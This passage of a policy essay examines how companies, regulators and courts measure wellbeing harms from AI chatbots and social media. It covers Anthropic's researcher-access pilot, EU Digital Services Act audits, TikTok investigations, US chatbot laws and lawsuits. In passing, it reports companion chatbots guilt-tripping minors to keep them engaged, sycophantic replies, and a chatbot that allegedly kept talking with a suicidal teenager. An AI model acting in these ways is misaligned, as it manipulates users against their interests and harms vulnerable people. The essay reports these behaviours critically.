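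The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the groups were free to publish, even if the results embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups had described the method, and says the findings are entirely their own. It also released the data the groups received, so other researchers can check their conclusions.

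The company still controlled much of the research. According to *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, partly because it expected problems in a pilot. It paid for the analysis, left out business customers, and made the final decision about what to share. It redacted or removed clusters covering 4.28% of conversations in Stanford's study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's, mostly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards. It gave a reason each time, but the groups had to take those reasons on trust. These shares are small for most purposes, but they are 20 to 29 times as large as 0.15%, so a company could hide a rare harm with a similar amount of redaction.

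Errors in the questions were a more immediate problem. The tool is sensitive to wording, so a badly phrased question can put conversations into misleading categories. These mistakes are hard to notice because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's staff revise a question many times over several weeks to deal with this. The outside groups couldn't do this because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

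They tested their questions on WildChat instead, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than conversations with Claude do, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations. In Oxford's study, Anthropic removed the results of one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

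Questions about harm are especially risky because Claude, when asked what it did wrong in each conversation, will name something every time, even when it did nothing wrong. The tool's instructions also favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, a reply that agrees with the user can end up in a cluster labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option and strongly advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

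That advice rules out the use that matters most for wellbeing metrics. If each conversation came from a different person, two samples of 250,000 would be almost large enough to detect a 20% change in a sign that 0.15% of people show. But the researchers would also need a classifier that they had tested against real conversations, and a second sample from after the launch. Anthropic's published accuracy check, in which about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster, covered only what conversations were about, not judgements about users' feelings or Claude's behaviour.

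In early results, the Oxford group found that people seemed more positive when Claude was warm and more satisfied when it simply helped. Claude judged both its own manner and the user's mood, so part of that link could come from Claude reading friendly conversations generously. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic's earlier study of disempowerment found users regularly delegating significant decisions in only about one conversation in 113. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct, but a reader who saw only one could be misled about how much people hand over to Claude.

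None of the three groups studied emotional reliance, and the pilot's design would have made that difficult. Each study took a single random sample, so the researchers could not follow a person from month to month or ask how their life was going.

Stronger privacy protections could make rare harms even harder to study. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the released data, and they couldn't. But they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so the company plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This will protect people better but also remove more of the small clusters where an unusual harm might first appear.

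Donated conversations could partly solve the wording problem. If a few thousand Claude users agreed to let researchers read their chats, an outside group could test its questions on those instead of WildChat, correct the mistakes and have Anthropic run the final version on a much larger sample. The donors wouldn't be typical users, but their conversations would at least be with Claude. Anthropic says it is looking for better ways to help outsiders develop their questions. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has invited other researchers to apply but has not promised how many it will accept.

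## What legal audits, reporting duties and lawsuits can force into the open

Anthropic chose who took part in its pilot and can decline to run another. Regulators and courts can demand information that companies would rather keep private. Their findings on wellbeing so far depend on what the law lets them ask for and who does the checking.

### Risk reports in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each of these companies must assess its service's "systemic risks", which include harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request, according to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems*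 (2023), while the public gets a report.

The Act doesn't list the numbers that a report must contain, so companies choose them. Meta doesn't treat wellbeing as a separate risk area for Facebook or Instagram, because it considers wellbeing relevant to every risk area (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). That is a defensible way to organise a report, but it leaves no wellbeing rating that could worsen from year to year. TikTok had no category for excessive use in 2023 and added one in 2024, after the Commission began investigating it.

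TikTok's 2025 report rates "online engagement" as a medium risk after accounting for its safeguards. This one rating covers long sessions, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges, for both teenagers and adults. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), Isola shows how little evidence supports the rating. TikTok's main safeguard spreads out videos that are allowed but could do harm in large doses, but TikTok's evidence is the number of videos it removed for breaking the rules. TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out keywords or hashtags. That is under 6% of its EU users even if TikTok only just meets the 45-million-user threshold, and it doesn't show whether the filters changed what those people saw.

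*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the EU reports with documents from American lawsuits and found that both TikTok and Meta tracked night-time use, very heavy use and the uptake of safety tools in detail. TikTok's leadership had also decided that its screen-time tools must not cut the time spent by minors and excessive users by more than 5%, which is 12 minutes for a teenager who watches four hours a day. TikTok's EU report listed the tools as a safeguard but did not mention this limit.

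These documents show that TikTok's European report could have included far more evidence, though they don't prove it was wrong, since many are several years old and concern American users. The civil society group ECNL (2026) reviewed companies' risk reports and also found that the reports lacked relevant metrics and data.

### Auditors chosen by the company

Each company must also hire and pay an independent auditor once a year to check whether it has followed the Act. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first reports came out in late 2024 and found almost nothing on wellbeing.

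Some of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act left out subjects that the European Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY gave no opinion on Facebook's risk assessment or safeguards, and KPMG gave none on TikTok's. Both firms argued that the Commission might find evidence that contradicted theirs. As a result, they gave no opinion where regulators had the most doubts. Holznagel finds no such exemption in the Act. FTI Consulting audited X while the Commission was investigating the same duties there, and still reported that it had not seen evidence of "robust and effective" risk assessments.

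Where auditors did examine risk assessments, they mostly checked the procedure. At YouTube, EY inspected the criteria for scoring each risk but doesn't appear to have judged for itself how risky the service was. It also declined to give any opinion on how YouTube's algorithms were designed or monitored. Its contract with Meta left the company to define ambiguous terms in the law, so Meta helped set the standard it had to meet.

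The system may also reward vague audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors had checked YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on advertising and on users' control over recommendations. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked the evidence to tell whether its controls had worked throughout the year, and TikTok got a worse result. YouTube's auditors said they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that it could tell minors from adults, gave no accuracy figure, and passed it. A company that can choose its auditor therefore has a reason to avoid a candid one. However, four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain more.

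KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% in the second round of audits. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the subject. Companies may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. Auditors still reached no conclusion about risk assessment at several social media companies. The overall verdicts are also hard to interpret. X received no negative opinion on any single duty but failed overall because of the number of investigations into it. Auditors gave Facebook and Instagram no overall verdict for the same reason.

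### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission's investigators have gone much further than the auditors. In February 2026, after examining TikTok's internal data and documents, they issued a preliminary finding that its design was addictive. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission thought TikTok's time limits did little because users could easily dismiss them. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective screen breaks.

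In November the Commission issued a further preliminary finding, on TikTok's "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. Officials said no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

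Removing one engagement metric may not be enough. Facebook's ranking formula promoted angry posts even though it rewarded comments and reshares, which take more deliberate effort than watching. TikTok would need to show that its new signals reduce repeated exposure to harmful videos, perhaps by publishing results from a holdout test, in which some users keep the old ranking.

TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and has promised to fight those from February. When the Commission announced the February findings, it had not made a final decision on either set. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so the maximum fine could be around $11 billion. That is enough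 to compete with the revenue from longer sessions, but TikTok has had years to keep earning that revenue since the Commission opened its investigation in early 2024.

### Researchers' access to data, and ChatGPT

The Act also lets researchers request data that companies don't publish. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's for the big American companies, and must show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU, that they are independent of commercial interests and that they can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, the company must hand over the data or propose an alternative if, for instance, the request would expose trade secrets.

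This route opened fully only in October 2025, when detailed rules came into force. The rules' examples of data that researchers can request include the results of A/B tests on new features. If the company ran a wellbeing survey, a researcher could therefore ask how a launch affected both engagement and the survey results. That would be the most direct outside check yet on whether a metric ever changed a decision.

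Audits may make compliance look better than it is. KPMG found no negative opinions on data access in the second round of audits, but the auditors had done limited testing. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

ChatGPT will soon come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot in this group (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It will have to assess risks to wellbeing, hire an auditor and answer requests from approved researchers.

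The label matters because the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces and its main rule protecting minors apply to "online platforms", which don't include search engines. It is also unclear how far a designation based on search will cover conversations about loneliness or divorce. The Act doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish its emotional reliance figures, and OpenAI could follow TikTok and rate reliance as a medium risk.

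The first large platforms came under the rules in August 2023 and published their risk reports and audits about 15 months later. On the same schedule, OpenAI's would appear around April 2028. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million EU users don't have to produce any.

### What American rules make chatbot companies report

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It rightly asked both how they make money from engagement and how they measure and monitor harm before and after launch, especially to children. But the FTC used its power to study an industry, so the companies answer in confidence and the public learns only what the agency decides to publish. Its earlier study of social media and video companies began in December 2020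 and produced a public report in September 2024.

State laws require less information but make some of it public. These are the main reporting and reminder duties in three of them:

| | In force | Reminders during long chats | Numbers the company must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human | None |
| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is AI | Crisis referrals in the past year, to a state office, from July 2027 |
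| Washington (HB 2225) | January 2027 | Every three hours that the chatbot is AI, or every hour for minors | Crisis referrals in the past year, on its website |

All three laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. None requires a company to report emotional reliance, time spent or any effect on users' lives. California's legislators removed a requirement for regular outside audits before passing SB 243.

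The one number that California and Washington collect, the count of crisis-line referrals, is hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in danger, because the company has more users, or because its detector has improved. If the number of users in crisis stayed the same, a drop like the one Common Sense Media found in how often ChatGPT named a hotline would cut referrals by about 30%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that fewer people were suicidal. The states could fix much of this by also requiring companies to report how many conversations they flagged as risky and an error rate for the detector.

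The reminders will reach few people. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged only 28 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and someone can become attached to an assistant without ever talking to it for three hours at a stretch.

Washington's law, passed in 2026, also bans certain ways of keeping minors engaged, such as a companion that acts lonely or guilt-trips them when they try to leave. Oregon passed a similar law in early 2026. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports regulating conduct in this way when results are hard to measure. But such bans work only for tactics that legislators can describe in advance, and training a model on user approval may produce others.

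### Lawsuits as a late but thorough audit

If an American lawsuit survives early motions to dismiss, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, revealed Meta's Mercury study, its survey results and TikTok's 5% limit. A company in discovery can't hand over only its best year or favourite metric, as it could if it were sharing data voluntarily.

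Litigation is slow, however. Meta designed the Mercury experiment in 2019, but the public didn't learn about it until November 2025. Courts also keep most documents confidential until someone files them, and lawyers file the ones that help their case. The evidence that does come out can conflict. Kentucky's complaint put the effect of TikTok's time-limit tool at about 1.5 minutes a day, while an expert for the school districts cites a test in which screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends. The tests may have covered different tools or users, and a proper audit would establish whether they did.

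Two juries decided against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that it had misled the public about how safe its apps were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In August, Meta settled with a large group of states during another trial and agreed to the compulsory time limits described earlier.

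The settlement will probably change more than the verdicts, which were cheap for Meta. Its revenue was around $200 billion in 2025, so $375 million is about 16 hours of revenue. A product change that permanently cut revenue by 1% would cost Meta $2 billion a year. But hundreds of other claims were pending, and a thousand awards like the one in Los Angeles would come to $6 billion.

Lawsuits also address severe harm to one person much better than slight harm to millions. A civil court asks whether the product more likely than not caused this plaintiff's injury. Suppose 10% of heavy users would have become depressed anyway, and the product raises this to 12%. For any one depressed user, the chance that the product was responsible is 2 in 12, or 17%. Without other evidence, an average plaintiff could win only if the product had more than doubled the rate. Effects as small as those in the deactivation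 experiments would almost never meet that threshold, however many people they reached.

Chat logs can supply that other evidence. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation. If that is right, the company had a working measure of danger but didn't use it to make any decisions. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Under California's reporting rule, a case like this could add 100 referrals to the reported total and be mistaken for evidence that the safety system worked.

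The early case against Character.AI produced an important legal ruling but exposed little evidence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims over her son's death go ahead, treating the app as a product that could have a defective design. The judge also declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026. Families may have good reasons to settle, but the public then doesn't hear the companies' staff explain under oath how they weighed engagement against safety.

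### Whether liability discourages research

Documents showing that a company knew about a harm are valuable to the people suing it. In California, a jury can award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which plaintiffs often try to prove with the company's own research. A company might conclude that it is safer not to study whether its products cause harm.

There are signs of this at Meta, where one employee had worried that the Mercury results would leak. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta couldn't use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

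A company's incentive to study harms depends on what it expects to do with the results. Suppose a study has a 30% chance of finding a serious harm. Fixing the harm would cost $10 million in lost engagement and prevent $40 million in claims. If the company doesn't fix it, a jury that learns the company knew will add $100 million in damages. A company that would fix the problem gains $9 million on average from doing the study, and a company that wouldn't fix it loses $30 million. So liability mainly discourages research at companies that don't intend to act on the findings.

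That is only partly reassuring, because a company may not know in advance whether it will act, and even if it fixes a harm promptly, its study is evidence for everyone it hurt earlier. To avoid discouraging safety fixes, American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove negligence, but this protection doesn't reliably cover the study that led to the fix.

The Raine family's lawsuit didn't stop OpenAI from publishing its estimates of suicidal planning and emotional reliance two months later. Publishing can help a company show that it takes a problem seriously, especially if the same post announces an improvement. The research most at risk is probably the kind that Meta stopped, an experiment testing whether the product as a whole makes people worse off.

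Legislators could keep such studies out of court, but the people harmed would then lose important evidence. Requiring the studies seems better, because a company then couldn't escape liability by not doing them.

### A duty of loyalty

The law could also change what companies owe their users. Lange proposes that developers should owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, the traditional duties of a fiduciary, who is legally obliged to act in another person's interest. Lange argues that these duties arise when a developer designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites them to rely on it. They would apply to a general assistant that remembers months of personal conversations, but not to a tool that someone uses once. A companion app would have to do more than a general assistant to satisfy them.

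A company could break its duty of loyalty without harming anyone, so nobody would have to prove what caused one person's depression. It would be enough to show that the company had let an engagement metric shape training in a way that set its interests against the user's. The company would then have to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. It might eliminate the conflict by removing return visits from the criteria for choosing models.

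Legal scholars have argued for years about a similar duty to users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a social media company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from the engagement that hurts users. They also doubted that courts could enforce such a broad duty against an entire business model. The shareholder objection also applies to AI companies with investors, though a statute could put the duty to users first. Courts would also have to decide when a warmer tone serves the user and when it serves the company. When users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI had evidence that a warmer tone would serve both.

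A duty of loyalty would be much easier to enforce if companies had to record which metrics they used in each launch decision. Without those records, a user would need a lawsuit and several years of discovery to find out which metrics a company used.

### Audits that a company can't choose or redefine

The audit market is flawed because the company picks and pays the auditor. There is good evidence from another industry that changing this works. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared factories audited for pollution in the usual way with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and double-checked by other inspectors. The usual auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they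 audited then polluted less.

Wellbeing is harder to measure than smoke, and only a few firms understand AI models well enough to audit them. The same basic design could still work, with AI companies paying into a fund and a regulator assigning the auditors. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms or a state-funded audit body as other options. Britain already has a version for particular investigations. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the British regulator, Ofcom, can commission a "skilled person's report" on an online service or have the company commission one with Ofcom's approval.

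An independent auditor also needs something definite to check. Before a launch, companies could register their wellbeing metrics, stating the questions or detector they will use, how large a decline would block the launch, and when they will publish the result. They could still improve a metric if they ran the old and new versions together for a time. That overlap would have explained why the emotional reliance score of OpenAI's August model rose 18 points between October and November.

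Companies would register easy metrics if left to choose their own, so a regulator should choose at least some of them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that platforms aren't well placed to set comparable measures alone, and recommends user surveys and product experiments. The auditor should also keep some test conversations secret so that companies can't train on them. Reporting duties also need enforcement. American law requires many medical trials to report their results within a year, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% had done so on time.

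Mandatory holdouts would provide the most useful evidence. A large AI company would withhold new launches from some users for six months or a year, survey them and other users about loneliness, sleep and contact with other people, and publish the results with the change in engagement. Readers could then see whether the launches had increased use of the product while making users' lives worse.

ChatGPT has enough users for a holdout test to detect small changes in rare harms. For example, 0.15% of users show heightened attachment. If OpenAI held out 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, or 12 million people, and compared them with everyone else, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of about 2% in that share. This assumes the detector works equally well in both groups. Surveys would need far fewer people.

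The company would have to give safety fixes to everyone, and it couldn't keep an old model running indefinitely, so it might need to run several shorter holdouts. Those would miss slow effects such as losing touch with friends. Users should know that they might be part of an experiment and be able to leave it. A small company couldn't detect rare harms this way, but it could still run the surveys. Because the group would be random and the publication date fixed in advance, hiding a bad result would be much harder than it was for Meta, which had run a pilot study that nobody outside the company knew about.
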